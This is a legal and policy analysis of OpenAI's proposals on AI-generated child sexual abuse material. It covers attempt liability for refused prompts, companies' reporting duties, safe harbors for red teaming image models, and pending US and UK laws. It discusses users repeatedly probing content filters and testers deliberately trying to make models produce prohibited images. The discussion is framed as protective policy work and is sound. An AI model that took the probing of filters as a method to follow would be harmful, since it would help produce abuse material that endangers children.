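The important difference is that Carpenter believed the girl was real. If he had been right, a child would have been abused. A user who asks for a picture of an invented child has made no such mistake, and no child would be abused even if the request succeeded. The court called a substantial step a "demonstration of dangerousness", and a prompt for a fully synthetic image demonstrates much less dangerousness.

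### Four requests

Suppose an adult asks an AI system once for a sexually explicit, photorealistic picture of an invented child, is refused, and never tries again. This is probably already a federal crime if the completed image would be obscene. It would still be a poor case to prosecute, because a single prompt could reflect curiosity, a dare or a test of the filter. Someone who expected and wanted a refusal did not intend to obtain the image.

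This person also gets little legal benefit from stopping. The Model Penal Code has a defense for people who voluntarily abandon an attempt, but by the time of the refusal the user has already done everything needed to commit the crime. This is in some tension with the ChatGPT warnings that direct users toward help, described in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

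Suppose the same person sends twenty such requests over three evenings, each more explicit than the last. The defense could argue that after nineteen refusals the user could not have expected to succeed. A jury would be unlikely to believe that, since people seldom keep asking for something they do not want. OpenAI describes this kind of repeated testing, and under *Carpenter* the case would be reasonably strong if the image would have been obscene.

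The case against a user is stronger still when the request includes a real child's photograph, even if the user sends it only once. The user has selected a victim and uploaded a file, so the evidence goes beyond the words of the prompt. In most courts, prosecutors would not have to prove obscenity. But if the user asked only for a nude picture, the attempt might fall outside the federal child pornography definition, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover creating a picture. A state law on fake nudes of minors, such as Ohio's SB 393, would make the attempt provision much more useful in such cases. It would also expose teenagers to felony charges for requests about classmates, and the blueprint does not propose treating them separately.

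A novelist who asks a chatbot to help write about child abuse may use some of the same words as an offender, but the federal CSAM statutes cover visual depictions, so a request for prose is not an attempt to produce CSAM. It could still break OpenAI's rules, because OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* lists attempts to obtain sexual stories about minors among the abuse the company sees. If the novelist asked for an explicit illustration, the literary purpose might help show that the work was not obscene, but it would not disprove an intent to create the picture. A good motive does not cancel intent, so a researcher who hopes to make the system fail has the same difficulty.

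### What prosecutors have charged so far

No publicly reported prosecution appears to be based on a refused prompt alone. Some investigations start with prompts, and prosecutors use prompts as evidence, but the charges usually concern files.

The most developed example is the federal case against Cody Prater of Ohio. According to the Justice Department, he used a text-to-image program to turn prompts into photorealistic depictions of abuse. The trial court rejected his First Amendment challenge, and a jury then convicted him of receiving and possessing both child pornography and obscene depictions of minors. The case was based on the finished material, though the prompts helped explain where images came from.

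Arrests in 2026 followed a similar pattern. In a Pennsylvania case, NCMEC flagged a Grok account, and investigators found the account and multiple computer-generated files on the suspect's phone, according to WPXI's *Pennsylvania man accused of creating AI-generated child pornography faces federal charges* (2026). In Nashville, SpaceXAI reported that a user had uploaded 153 CSAM files to Grok. Nashville Banner's *Recent Nashville arrests highlight AI's role in online child sexual exploitation* (2026) reports that police arrested him over files that were not AI-generated.

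The closest thing to an attempt case comes from Louisiana. State agents searched a man's home and arrested him after a tip that he had uploaded an abuse image to an AI platform to create sexual content of a child, according to *Attorney General Liz Murrill's Louisiana Bureau of Investigation Arrests Slidell Man*. But the upload is already evidence of possession, so prosecutors do not need attempt law.

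The attempt provision would be needed when a user sends only text or an innocent photograph, but nobody has published a count of such cases. NCMEC counted more than 30,000 attempts in 2025 in which people both uploaded a file and typed a prompt, but this figure does not separate abuse images from ordinary photographs. NCMEC also receives reports about text prompts alone and about requests to make nude images from children's social media photos, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. Those reports are the best measure of what OpenAI's proposal would add, but the published totals do not list them separately.

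### How new state laws handle AI requests

No state appears to name prompts in its criminal code, though Louisiana has come closest. According to the Louisiana Legislature, *SB No. 42* changed the definition of "produce", effective August 1, 2026, to include causing CSAM "to be digitally generated, including by artificial intelligence". Under this definition, a user who has an AI generate the picture has produced it. Louisiana's general attempt law then covers a request the AI refuses, because a person's chance of success is immaterial under that law.

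This is a neater solution than OpenAI's list because it fixes the one word that AI makes doubtful and leaves the rest to established law. But it does not solve the constitutional problem, because the bill also covers synthetic images that a reasonable person would find virtually indistinguishable from a child, and those images are not necessarily obscene.

A second law from the Louisiana Legislature, *Act 211 (SB 110)* (2026), avoids attempt doctrine by making it a crime to use a child's image with the intent to train an AI model to produce CSAM. The crime is complete when the person uses the image with that intent, even if the model never works. A legislature could write a prompt offense the same way, but it would be riskier because a prompt may not involve a picture of a real child.

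By contrast, the Cicero Institute's *AI Model Bill* (2025), a template for state legislators, makes it an offense to knowingly or intentionally use an AI system to generate the material. That wording seems to require a finished image, so prosecuting someone whose request the system refused would still require the state's attempt law. Florida's July 2026 change also concerns finished material. It raised the creation or transmission of AI-generated CSAM from a third-degree to a second-degree felony, according to The Alligator's *A new Florida law makes the creation of AI-generated sexual material* (2026).

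Other states have focused on the tools. Minnesota's law restricts access to and use of "nudification" technology, according to CBS News' *Minnesota Gov. Walz signs first-of-its-kind law to stop AI being used*. The Wyoming Legislature's *HB0102* (2026) punishes people who knowingly develop or distribute AI systems specifically designed to create child pornography. These laws target services that would not refuse such requests, and those services probably do more damage than users whose requests fail.

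### Objections to punishing prompts

*Williams* rebuts most of the objection that a prompt is only words and that punishing it comes close to punishing a thought. A request for illegal material is an act directed at getting it, and a prompt is also an instruction that operates a machine. But this reasoning applies only if the requested image would have been illegal. Where a state bans synthetic images without requiring obscenity, as North Dakota appears to, its attempt law has the same constitutional defect as the ban. A court might save a conviction over a finished picture by finding the picture obscene, but that is much harder when no picture exists.

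Chat logs can also be poor evidence of intent. They may not show who was typing, and a refusal shows how a filter classified the request, not what the user meant. The U.S. Supreme Court was confident that juries can infer intent from words, and it left close cases to the requirement of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. That requirement protects people at trial but does less for someone whose devices police have seized because of a misunderstood sentence.

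OpenAI recommends that people review automated flags before a company reports them, and that reports include the prompt and the sequence of events, such as repeated attempts. Both would help, but a legislature could go further and require repeated requests or an uploaded photograph of a real child before allowing a prosecution based only on refused prompts. This would give up cases based on a single prompt without such a photograph, which are the most likely to catch the wrong person.

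The privacy objection is harder to answer. If a prompt can be a crime, companies have more reason to search and store what users type, and investigators have more reason to ask for it. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* describes a request from Homeland Security investigators in a child abuse case as possibly the first of its kind. The usual reply is correct that online services already look for CSAM and that users have no right to use a company's servers to make it, but finding the few criminal prompts means examining a huge number of lawful and often very personal ones. The blueprint warns against "broad over-collection" only in its advice on reporting suspected enticement or trafficking, and OpenAI could easily extend that warning to prompts.

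Finally, attempt liability could conflict with the right to keep obscene material at home, which the Seventh Circuit applied to fully synthetic images in *Anderegg*. If the government cannot punish a person for keeping such an image, it should not be able to punish an attempt to keep one. A defendant could also cite *Williams*, which described unprotected requests as requests for things that are "unlawful to possess".

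The conflict is smaller in practice than it looks. A person who sends a prompt to an online service is trying to produce or receive an image, and *Anderegg* did not protect either. People who run a model on their own computers have a better claim to the privacy of the home, but police will rarely learn of their failed requests. If a higher court extends the right to production at home, it will also have to decide whether the right covers requests sent to a company's server.

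## The proposal to protect companies that detect, report and test

OpenAI's first two proposals would criminalize more conduct and expose some people who work on child safety to prosecution. A researcher testing whether an image generator can produce CSAM has to prompt it to do so, and a good motive is no defense to an attempt charge. The third proposal is a safe harbor for people who do such testing and for companies doing more routine work, such as scanning files and reporting users.

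OpenAI asks states to protect good-faith efforts to:

1. detect child exploitation
2. report CSAM to NCMEC and cooperate with law enforcement
3. preserve evidence for investigations
4. conduct safety research and red teaming
5. develop technologies and best practices for protecting children

The safe harbor would not cover "negligent, reckless, or unlawful conduct". Companies want protection for testing because a test that produces a prohibited image is unlawful, so the exclusion, taken literally, cancels the fourth item. OpenAI presumably means conduct that is unlawful for some other reason, such as an employee keeping the images, but a statute would have to say so.

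OpenAI also doesn't make clear who would qualify. It refers to "providers", so a university lab or a nonprofit like Thorn might not be covered. The "unintended liability" OpenAI wants to remove could mean criminal charges, lawsuits or both. These gaps hardly matter for reporting, because Congress has already settled both questions there.

### The federal duty to report

Section 2258A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), requires a provider that learns of an apparent child pornography offense to report it to the CyberTipline "as soon as reasonably possible". If an offense only seems planned or imminent, the provider may report it but does not have to. The U.S. Congress's *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), or REPORT Act, extended mandatory reporting to child sex trafficking and online enticement.

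The duty to report begins only when a provider has actual knowledge. Congress stated that providers do not have to monitor their users or search for illegal material, so a company that never looks does not break the law. The fines apply only to a knowing and willful failure to report. The REPORT Act raised the maximum fine for a first failure from $150,000 to $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones. Later failures can cost the largest providers $1 million each.

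Section 2258A leaves the contents of a report to the provider's "sole discretion". A provider may include the user's identity and location, the time of the upload, the file and the whole conversation around it, or very little of this. This helps explain why NCMEC could not use many of the reports it received from X.AI.

The offenses that trigger the reporting duty include those in section 2252A, the main child pornography statute, but not those in section 1466A, the obscenity statute. A provider that finds a lifelike synthetic image must therefore report it as apparent child pornography, but it need not report an obscene cartoon. It is less clear whether a provider must report a text prompt that its system refused, because there is no picture, and a request for an image of an invented child may be an attempt only under the obscenity statute. OpenAI says in *Combating online child sexual exploitation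 & abuse* (2025) that it reports every instance of CSAM, including requests, to NCMEC, though some of those reports are probably voluntary.

A provider that files a report must also keep its contents for a year. The REPORT Act extended this period from 90 days and lets providers keep the material longer to reduce or prevent child exploitation. It also requires them to store the material in line with the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) cites Stanford researchers who found that police struggled to pursue cases because the old period was so short.

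### The immunity companies already have

Section 2258B protects companies that carry out these duties. Nobody may bring a civil claim or a criminal charge in any federal or state court against a provider, or its directors, officers, employees or agents, over the performance of its reporting and preservation responsibilities. PolicyRisk's *Limited Liability for the Reporting, Storage, and Handling of Certain Visual Depictions*, which reprints the current text, gives the exceptions. A provider loses its immunity if it:

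- engaged in intentional misconduct
- acted with actual malice
- recklessly disregarded a substantial risk of physical injury, without legal justification
- acted for a purpose unrelated to its duties under this and related laws

The federal exceptions do not include ordinary negligence. If a company carelessly reported an innocent customer, who then lost a job over the investigation, federal law would probably block the customer's lawsuit. OpenAI's safe harbor would not, because it does not cover negligence. For reporting and preservation, OpenAI is therefore asking states for less protection than companies already have. A state that adopted the proposal could not remove the federal protection, because Congress barred these claims from state courts too.

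In Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025), Pfefferkorn describes companies' fear that they will label a picture as AI-generated when it shows a real child, and that a police officer will set the report aside while the abuse continues. She adds that the immunity for reports does not always hold in practice. A safe harbor that excludes negligence would do little to reassure companies, because a plaintiff would call a wrong label negligent.

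The larger gap in section 2258B is that it does not clearly protect work done before a report. Scanning uploads and reviewing flagged files are not clearly "reporting or preservation responsibilities", and building a detection tool may never lead to a report. The legal risk to an ordinary moderator looks small, if only because prosecutors depend on companies that report for most of their leads. The risk is more serious for developers of detection software, who need abuse images to test it.

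Thorn's engineers, for example, cannot simply collect such images. David Rust-Smith, a senior engineer there, told Mithani that when a model performs badly, his team has to wait for feedback from partners who have permission to store and review the material. A state safe harbor could help with detection and tool development, but it would protect only against state charges.

### New York's bill

OpenAI has already supported one state bill on the subject, New York's Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, sponsored by Senator Michelle Hinchey and Assemblymember Alex Bores. In its *Memorandum of Support*, OpenAI praises the bill for "ensuring clear statutory protections" for reporting, cooperation and proactive work to detect, classify, monitor and mitigate harmful AI-generated content.

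*Senate Bill S3174* (New York State Senate, 2025) does much less than its title and OpenAI's description suggest. It amends one paragraph of section 245.15 of New York's Penal Law, which makes it a crime to publish someone's intimate image without consent. The amended paragraph would exempt actions connected with reporting or investigating potentially unlawful conduct in collaboration with law enforcement or NCMEC. Its examples include voluntary reporting and actions designed to prevent, identify, classify, monitor, mitigate or report images prohibited "under this section".

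Because of those last words, the exemption would apply only to the intimate-image offense. New York's child pornography offenses are in another part of the Penal Law, which the bill would not change. If a company's staff possessed CSAM while building a detection tool, the bill would not protect the company from a child pornography charge, the one it has most reason to fear.

The bill does not mention testing either. A lawyer could argue that red teaming is "designed to prevent" prohibited images, but only if the tester was collaborating with the police or NCMEC. Even then, the argument would be a defense only to a charge of sharing an intimate image, and a careful tester would not share any.

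In September 2025, OpenAI said it supported bills like New York's because existing law prevents companies from red teaming with CSAM. New York's bill would not solve that problem. The blueprint's request, published seven months later, is better in this respect because it names red teaming.

Hinchey introduced the bill on January 24, 2025. LegiList's *S 3174* lists the latest action as January 7, 2026, and shows the bill still in the Senate Codes Committee. Unlike the blueprint, the bill has no good-faith requirement and no exclusion for negligence, so it is a poor model for other states even on reporting.

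### Why testing is the harder case

In the same September 2025 post, OpenAI said that it is illegal to red team AI models with CSAM, "even simulated". That is slightly too broad, since the First Amendment generally protects a fully synthetic image that is not obscene. But a company could hardly rely on that protection for a testing program, because a jury might find some of the images obscene. The protection for home possession in *Anderegg* doesn't help either, because the tests happen at work and the tester produces the images.

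The legal risk is greatest for the most useful tests. A tester who hopes for a refusal probably lacks the intent needed for an attempt offense, but a good red teamer is trying to make the system fail. If the red teamer succeeds, they may have committed a production offense with a five-year minimum sentence, and the company has a prohibited file on its servers.

In 2024, Meta, Microsoft and Civitai, which hosts image models, adopted principles from Thorn that include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM, and OpenAI made the same commitments. Thorn ranks red teaming among the most significant precautions a developer can take. OpenAI had therefore promised to stress-test its models for child safety, but in 2025 it said that the most direct way of doing so was a crime. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, guidance from an industry group called the Tech Coalition,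 contains the same tension. It says testing should remain "within applicable legal boundaries" but also reflect how bad actors really try to misuse a system, which involves breaking the law.

### How companies respond to the risk

The best evidence on what companies do comes from a 2025 study by the Stanford researchers Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and Liu. They interviewed 52 people, including platform staff, police, educators, legislators and victims, and found that legal risk is hindering CSAM red teaming at mainstream AI companies, according to Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The interviews took place between mid-2024 and early 2025, according to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI).

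The interviews are good evidence that the law deters testing, though only some of the 52 interviewees worked on AI models. They don't show how many weaknesses companies have missed as a result, which would be hard for any study to measure because the tests that would have found those weaknesses were never run. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that red teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders accept no such limits.

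Companies say little in public about what they do instead. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material, but did not describe their methods. Rust-Smith said Thorn would do more testing itself if it knew which parts were legally risky. This suggests that legal uncertainty deters some testing, and that clear guidance on what is already lawful would help even if Congress did not change the law.

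Instead of prompting a model for a prohibited image, developers can lawfully infer whether it could produce one. Thorn suggests that a model able to depict both children and nude adults can probably combine them, so a developer can check for each ability separately. Developers can also try to remove one of the two abilities by filtering the training data.

Filtering training data may not be enough to remove a dangerous ability from a model. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, described an experiment in which her team automatically removed about 94% of the training data for a concept, such as images of children. The model could still combine that concept with a harmless one to produce a child wearing glasses. The results are preliminary, but they support OpenAI's case for testing models directly.

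Direct testing would help most with the products that large companies run themselves. Mithani notes that many AI-generated abuse images come from open-source models trained on data that included real abuse. Once people have downloaded such a model, the developer cannot fix their copies, even if a later test finds a problem. Pfefferkorn answers that tens of millions of people use the major companies' models every day, so making those models safer is still worthwhile. She is right, but the benefit is smaller than the total amount of AI-generated CSAM might suggest.

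### The request for testing with the Justice Department

OpenAI asks federal policymakers to protect "image-based red teaming with the U.S. Department of Justice" when testers act in good faith. The word "with" could mean that the department would approve the tests, take part in them or just promise not to prosecute. The term "image-based" could describe tests that try to get images out of a system, tests that put images into it, or both.

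The second ambiguity matters more. OpenAI has seen users upload CSAM to ChatGPT and ask for detailed descriptions of it. Testing directly whether the system catches such uploads would require abuse images, and if those were real, each test would use a record of a child's abuse. Testing whether a model will generate abuse material depicting an invented child uses no such record. Congress could reasonably allow this kind of test while leaving real material to NCMEC, which Mithani says is the only group federally authorized to handle CSAM.

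A state cannot solve the problem alone. Arkansas's law on possessing CSAM has an exception for adversarial testing, Mithani reports, but the exception does not bind federal prosecutors. A company that follows the state's rules could still face a federal charge for the same file, and might also face charges in another state where it has servers or staff.

A promise from the Justice Department would have the opposite weakness, because it would not bind state prosecutors. Pfefferkorn suggests that the department could issue a public "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute legitimate red teaming. The department set a precedent in 2022, when it adopted a policy against charging good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Before that policy, researchers had reason to keep quiet about security flaws they found.

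The comparison with security research is useful but imperfect, because a company's consent cannot make the production of CSAM lawful. The hacking law punishes access without authorization, so a company can make a test of its own computers lawful by agreeing to it. A charging policy for security research therefore mainly protected outsiders who had no permission. Here it would also have to protect companies that run their own tests.

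A policy is also easy to withdraw. Pfefferkorn makes the same point about executive orders, and President Trump revoked President Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office. Federal child pornography charges have no time limit, so a cautious company would have to consider every later administration too, although a tester who had relied on a withdrawn letter would have a strong argument that prosecution was unfair.

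The department could also make private agreements with individual companies. That might suit OpenAI, but as Pfefferkorn says, it does not scale. Small developers would be unlikely to get an agreement, and the public might never learn the terms.

The table compares the protection a company would get from each route.

| Route | Federal charges | State charges | Lawsuits by victims |
|---|---|---|---|
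| State testing exception | No protection | Protection in that state only | Depends on the wording |
| Justice Department policy | Protection until the department withdraws it | No protection | No protection |
| Private agreement with the department | Protection for that company, on the agreed terms | No protection | No protection |
| Act of Congress modeled on section 2258B | Protection | Protection | Depends on whether Congress includes them |

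Only an act of Congress could protect companies from both state and federal prosecution. Section 2258B is a precedent, since it already bars charges in both state and federal court. Pfefferkorn prefers this approach and recommends a short bill like the REPORT Act, which passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote. Such a law would also make the fourth item in OpenAI's state safe harbor largely unnecessary.

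### What Congress has considered

Two federal bills would protect companies doing related work. The PROACTIV AI Data Act would encourage developers to find, remove and report known CSAM in their training data, according to the Office of Senator John Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025). It would give legal protection to companies that followed its guidelines in good faith, the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training* reports. This could make it safer to clean a dataset, but the bill is about training data, while OpenAI wants to test model outputs. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on July 22, 2025, and was still there in May 2026, according to LegiList.

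The Safe Cloud Storage Act would protect cloud companies that store CSAM for police and prosecutors. It has advanced further, moving from the Senate to the House in May 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). It wouldn't help a red teamer, but its method is relevant. It covers a vendor only if the vendor has a contract with a law enforcement agency and meets specific security requirements.

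The REPORT Act used the same method for NCMEC's contracted vendors. They must encrypt the material, minimize the number of employees with access and pass an independent cybersecurity audit every year. They lose their immunity if they are negligent. Congress has been most willing to grant immunity when it knows in advance who will hold the files. OpenAI's exclusion for negligence is equally strict, but the blueprint has no equivalent of the contract or the audit.

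Pfefferkorn has also met a political objection on Capitol Hill, where some people feel that making red teaming safer for AI companies is "just helping Big Tech". OpenAI does have an interest in its own immunity. But if a company cannot test its model, it may well release it anyway, and children, rather than the company, would then bear most of the risk.

### The British scheme

The United Kingdom's Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government authorize testers in advance and exempt them from prosecution. The act became law on April 29, according to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026). Its section *Child sexual abuse image-generators* makes it an offense to make, possess or supply a tool made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images.

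An early version of the bill let a minister authorize tests under the exemption only to investigate image generators of this kind. On November 12, 2025, the Home Office minister Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, introduced a broader replacement that also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. According to a memorandum published by the UK Parliament, regulations under the new version can create defenses to a range of offenses for people authorized to test.

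The government's reasons were similar to OpenAI's. In the House of Lords, supporters argued that testers "could be liable to prosecution if they create illegal images during testing", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that technology companies and child safety charities could be authorized to test models before release. Some campaigners wanted the government to go further.

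The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes the act's testing defense as a delegated power, so a minister has to make regulations before a company can rely on it. Those regulations will contain the most important details, such as who may test and how they must store the results. The British example is therefore more useful to American legislators as a model for structuring a law than as evidence that authorized testing works.

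The British system differs from OpenAI's proposal mainly in timing. A British tester gets permission before running a test, whereas under a good-faith safe harbor a company would run the test first, and a prosecutor or court might decide later whether it had deserved protection.

### Who should judge good faith

Deciding afterward whether a company is protected is flexible, but it leaves the company with much of the uncertainty that now stops it from testing. If the safe harbor is an affirmative defense, a company could still face an investigation and a trial before a jury accepts its explanation. A flat exemption is better for honest testers, as long as dishonest ones can't easily claim it.

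Mithani reports fears that offenders could pose as safety workers to get protection for making CSAM. Someone with Steven Anderegg's technical background and files could claim to have been testing Stable Diffusion, and prosecutors might have trouble disproving it to a jury. Nothing suggests that Anderegg himself made this claim.

Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. This would exclude a lone person at home, though probably not an offender who registers a company and hires himself. It would also exclude independent researchers unless a developer agreed to work with them, and developers might choose the friendliest researchers. Outside researchers already risk losing their accounts when they test commercial systems without permission, and a safe harbor would not change a company's terms of service.

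Objective conditions would solve more of the problem than a rule about motives. A statute could require a company to register its testing program, write down the purpose and methods of each test before starting, run it only on secure company systems and log every request. An offender would find it hard to fabricate such a record afterwards, and a prosecutor could check the conditions without working out the tester's motives.

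Registration of this kind is a mild form of licensing. A stricter system, in which an agency approves each test, would give the public more control but could make testing too slow to be useful. Developers often test and change a model many times before release. Rust-Smith says that depending on outside partners already limits how quickly Thorn can work, and a government office would probably be slower.

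A reasonable compromise would be to license the organization and let it run its own tests under fixed rules, with an annual audit like the one for NCMEC's vendors. Tests that use real abuse images should need separate approval, because they affect actual victims. Tests that only measure whether a system refuses a text request, with image generation switched off, should need no license. The licensing office would be the weak point, because few government agencies employ people who understand both image models and child exploitation cases.

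### What happens to the images

OpenAI does not say what a company should do with the images its tests produce. If a red teamer gets a model to produce a lifelike abuse image, the company knows of an apparent child pornography offense committed by its own employee. Read literally, existing law (section 2258A) requires the company to report the offense to the CyberTipline and then preserve the image for a year. Section 2258B would protect the company from liability for making the report, but not for producing the image.

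A long testing program could send NCMEC thousands of such reports about children who do not exist, when its staff are already struggling to tell real victims from synthetic ones. A testing law should therefore exempt registered test outputs from the reporting duty, unless a tester has reason to think an image shows a real child. That could happen if a model reproduced a picture from its training data, and NCMEC would need to know.

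The law should also set a short deadline for destroying the images. A company could keep the request, the model version, the time and a severity score for the failure, which is enough to fix most problems and to prove later what the test involved. Developers may want to keep the images to train better filters. That is a legitimate use, but allowing it would turn a testing exemption into permission to build a collection of CSAM, so Congress should decide on it separately.

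Software could score many of the images and delete them before anyone sees them, which would also protect the testers. One platform employee told the Stanford researchers that AI-generated CSAM consists of "images out of nightmares now", and respondents in the study said it tends to be more violent or extreme than other material. People would still have to check some results, because detection tools vary in quality and do worse on less photorealistic images. A law could limit how many staff may see the images, as section 2258B already does for the images in reports.

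### Whether immunity would weaken victims' claims

OpenAI's proposal does not distinguish between immunity from criminal charges and immunity from lawsuits, which raise different concerns. A company needs criminal immunity before it can ask its employees to run these tests. It needs immunity from lawsuits much less. A company that tests only with invented children faces little risk of a lawsuit over the test, because a fully synthetic image has no victim who could sue.

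If a tester uses a photograph of a real child, a broad safe harbor could defeat a claim like the one in *Doe v. Boland*, where the lawyer who edited two girls' photographs also had a professional reason. Congress could avoid this by protecting testers only from prosecution, not from civil claims. Companies would then have a financial reason to test with generated faces instead of photographs of real children.

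Lawsuits over the released product are a greater concern. Suppose a company's red team finds that its image editor can turn school photographs into CSAM, and the company releases the editor anyway. A student whose classmate used the editor on her photograph would want to sue, and the test results would be the best evidence that the company knew of the danger. If a statute protected the company from any claim "arising from" its safety research, as section 2258B does for reporting, the company's lawyers would argue that the statute bars her lawsuit.

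OpenAI's exclusion for negligent and reckless conduct might defeat that argument, but the victim would have to litigate the question first. A better statute would state explicitly that immunity for testing a model does not cover releasing it, and that victims can use the test records as evidence. The drawback is that some companies might test less for fear of creating evidence against themselves, but a company that stopped testing for this reason would struggle to claim that its research was in good faith.

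In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin moved to amend the annual defense bill to include the STOP CSAM Act, which would let victims sue companies that host child sexual abuse material, according to MLex's *US senators add online safety provisions to the defense authorization* (2026). These lawsuits are compatible with the proposed immunity if the immunity stays narrow. Congress could protect an employee who makes a prohibited image in a registered test and still let a child sue the company over an image that one of its customers made.

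## The request for matching federal law

Apart from protection for testing, the blueprint makes two very general requests of federal policymakers. OpenAI asks them to back "aligned federal proposals" on the quality of company reports, evidence preservation, and accountability for online child exploitation. It also wants "harmonization" that reduces gaps between jurisdictions and makes the rules clearer for companies and police.

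OpenAI does not name a bill, though several were pending in April 2026 and one had already passed the Senate. It also does not say whose accountability it means. Some of the bills would punish offenders more severely, and one would let victims sue technology companies, so a company could sincerely support "accountability" while wanting only the tougher sentences.

### The ENFORCE Act

The U.S. Senate's *ENFORCE Act* would attach most of the consequences of a child pornography conviction to a conviction under section 1466A, the obscenity statute that prosecutors generally need for fully synthetic images. It would make these changes:

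- Prosecutors could bring section 1466A charges at any time, with no statute of limitations.
- People convicted under section 1466A would have to register as sex offenders.
- Judges would start from a presumption that the defendant should stay in jail until trial, except in cases of simple possession.
- Supervised release after prison would become mandatory.
- The images would stay with the government or the court, so defense lawyers would have to inspect them there instead of receiving copies.

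These changes would apply whether or not the picture was made with AI, and however realistic it is. Section 1466A covers drawings, so a person convicted of receiving an obscene cartoon would have to register too. The first change would also worry companies that test their own models, because it would remove the time limit on prosecuting an employee who makes obscene synthetic images in a test.

A separate part of the bill, on edited images, would remove the current production offense's requirement of intent to distribute and also cover images generated entirely by AI. The penalty would rise from a maximum of 15 years to between 5 and 20 years. The National Association of Attorneys General article describes this part as a change to the interstate commerce requirement, which greatly understates it.

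The same penalty would apply to attempts. Suppose someone uploads a real child's photograph, asks an AI system for a sexually explicit version to keep, and is refused. Federal prosecutors now have to treat this as attempted receipt or possession. The bill would let them charge attempted production, which describes the conduct much better. For pictures of real children, it would therefore give federal prosecutors much of what OpenAI's second proposal asks states to provide. But if prosecutors chose the production charge, the five-year minimum sentence would also apply to an 18-year-old who makes one such picture of a classmate and shows it to nobody.

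According to Thorn's *The ENFORCE Act*, members introduced the bill in the House on August 1, 2025, and in the Senate on October 23. It passed the Senate unanimously on December 16. According to his office, Senator John Cornyn said the bill would hold people accountable for using AI to create and distribute CSAM. Prosecutors can already charge those people, so for synthetic images the bill mainly changes what happens before trial and after conviction.

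LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists the bill as "held at the desk" in the House since December 17, 2025, which means the House had received it but not sent it to a committee. The National Association of Attorneys General reports that it was still waiting for House action in August 2026. Thorn and NCMEC, which both gave OpenAI feedback on the blueprint, support the bill. If the House does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

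### A bill to remove the defense for synthetic images

The Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act, which Representative Gus Bilirakis introduced in February 2025, would go much further. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, it would remove the defense that no actual minor was used to make the material, even if the material is AI-generated. It would also widen the definition of "sexually explicit conduct" to cover obscene depictions whether or not the person shown is clothed.

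A defendant who suggests that software made the picture, without proving it, already loses. This weakens the argument supporters can make that AI makes the defense too easy to raise. The bill would therefore add convictions mainly in cases where the defendant can persuade a jury that no real child was involved. *Free Speech Coalition* protects the pictures in those cases unless they are obscene.

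A court might accept the narrower definition that Congress adopted after that decision, even without the defense, particularly if the government could show that people with pictures of real abuse were escaping conviction. But the court would more likely see the result as a ban on lawful synthetic images with the main safeguard removed. The bill's drafters seem to have expected a challenge, since they included a clause that would save the rest of the act if a court struck down part of it.

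The bill was still in the House Judiciary Committee as of July 2026. It fits OpenAI's request for definitions without "unrealistic proof standards" better than anything on the company's federal list, but a state that copied the bill's approach would take a serious constitutional risk.

### The STOP CSAM Act

The STOP CSAM Act is the closest match to the blueprint's federal request because it covers reporting, evidence and accountability together. It would also cost technology companies the most. The version that Senators Grassley and Durbin filed as an amendment to the annual defense bill is 76 pages long (U.S. Senate, 2026).

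Providers can currently decide what to include in a CyberTipline report, but the bill would require them to include the user's name, email address, account identifier and internet address when these are reasonably available. A company that knowingly left them out would owe a civil penalty of $50,000 to $250,000, or three times as much if somebody was harmed as a result. This would directly address the problem with reports like those from X.AI that NCMEC at first could not use. The bill would also give companies at most 60 days to report and require them to report planned or imminent offenses, which is currently optional.

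Companies would have to indicate in each report whether a picture was made wholly or partly with AI or other software. This would be better than the "Generative AI" checkbox on NCMEC's form because it describes the picture rather than where a company found it, so an old photograph in a training dataset would no longer look like AI output. However, it would not distinguish fully synthetic images from edited ones, which is the difference investigators care about most.

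The bill would not require everything OpenAI recommends. The blueprint says reports should include the prompt and enough of a chat to understand it. The bill would require a company to include chats it found in a publicly available location, but most chatbot conversations are private. Including private chats would generally remain optional unless a user complained and supplied them or agreed to their inclusion.

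Tougher penalties could also produce more bad reports. A company would risk a large fine for knowingly failing to report, but little for reporting carelessly, since the penalty for false information applies only if the company knows the information is false. Amazon alone has already sent many false positives.

The bill would make it an offense to knowingly fail to preserve reported material. It would also protect providers that use this material in good faith to develop and train tools against exploitation, as long as they keep it among the employees doing the research. This protection could help a company build a detector, but it would not cover new images that a red teamer gets a model to produce. Thorn's engineers would gain little, because a provider that gave them the files would lose the protection.

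The most controversial part would let victims sue an online service that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly hosted child pornography or made it available. They could recover their actual losses or $300,000, plus legal fees. They could also sue a service or an app store that promoted or aided certain exploitation crimes. Section 230 of the Communications Act, which generally protects online services from liability for what users post, would not block these claims. The bill would also make it a crime for services to intentionally host the material or knowingly facilitate exploitation, with fines of up to $5 million in the worst cases.

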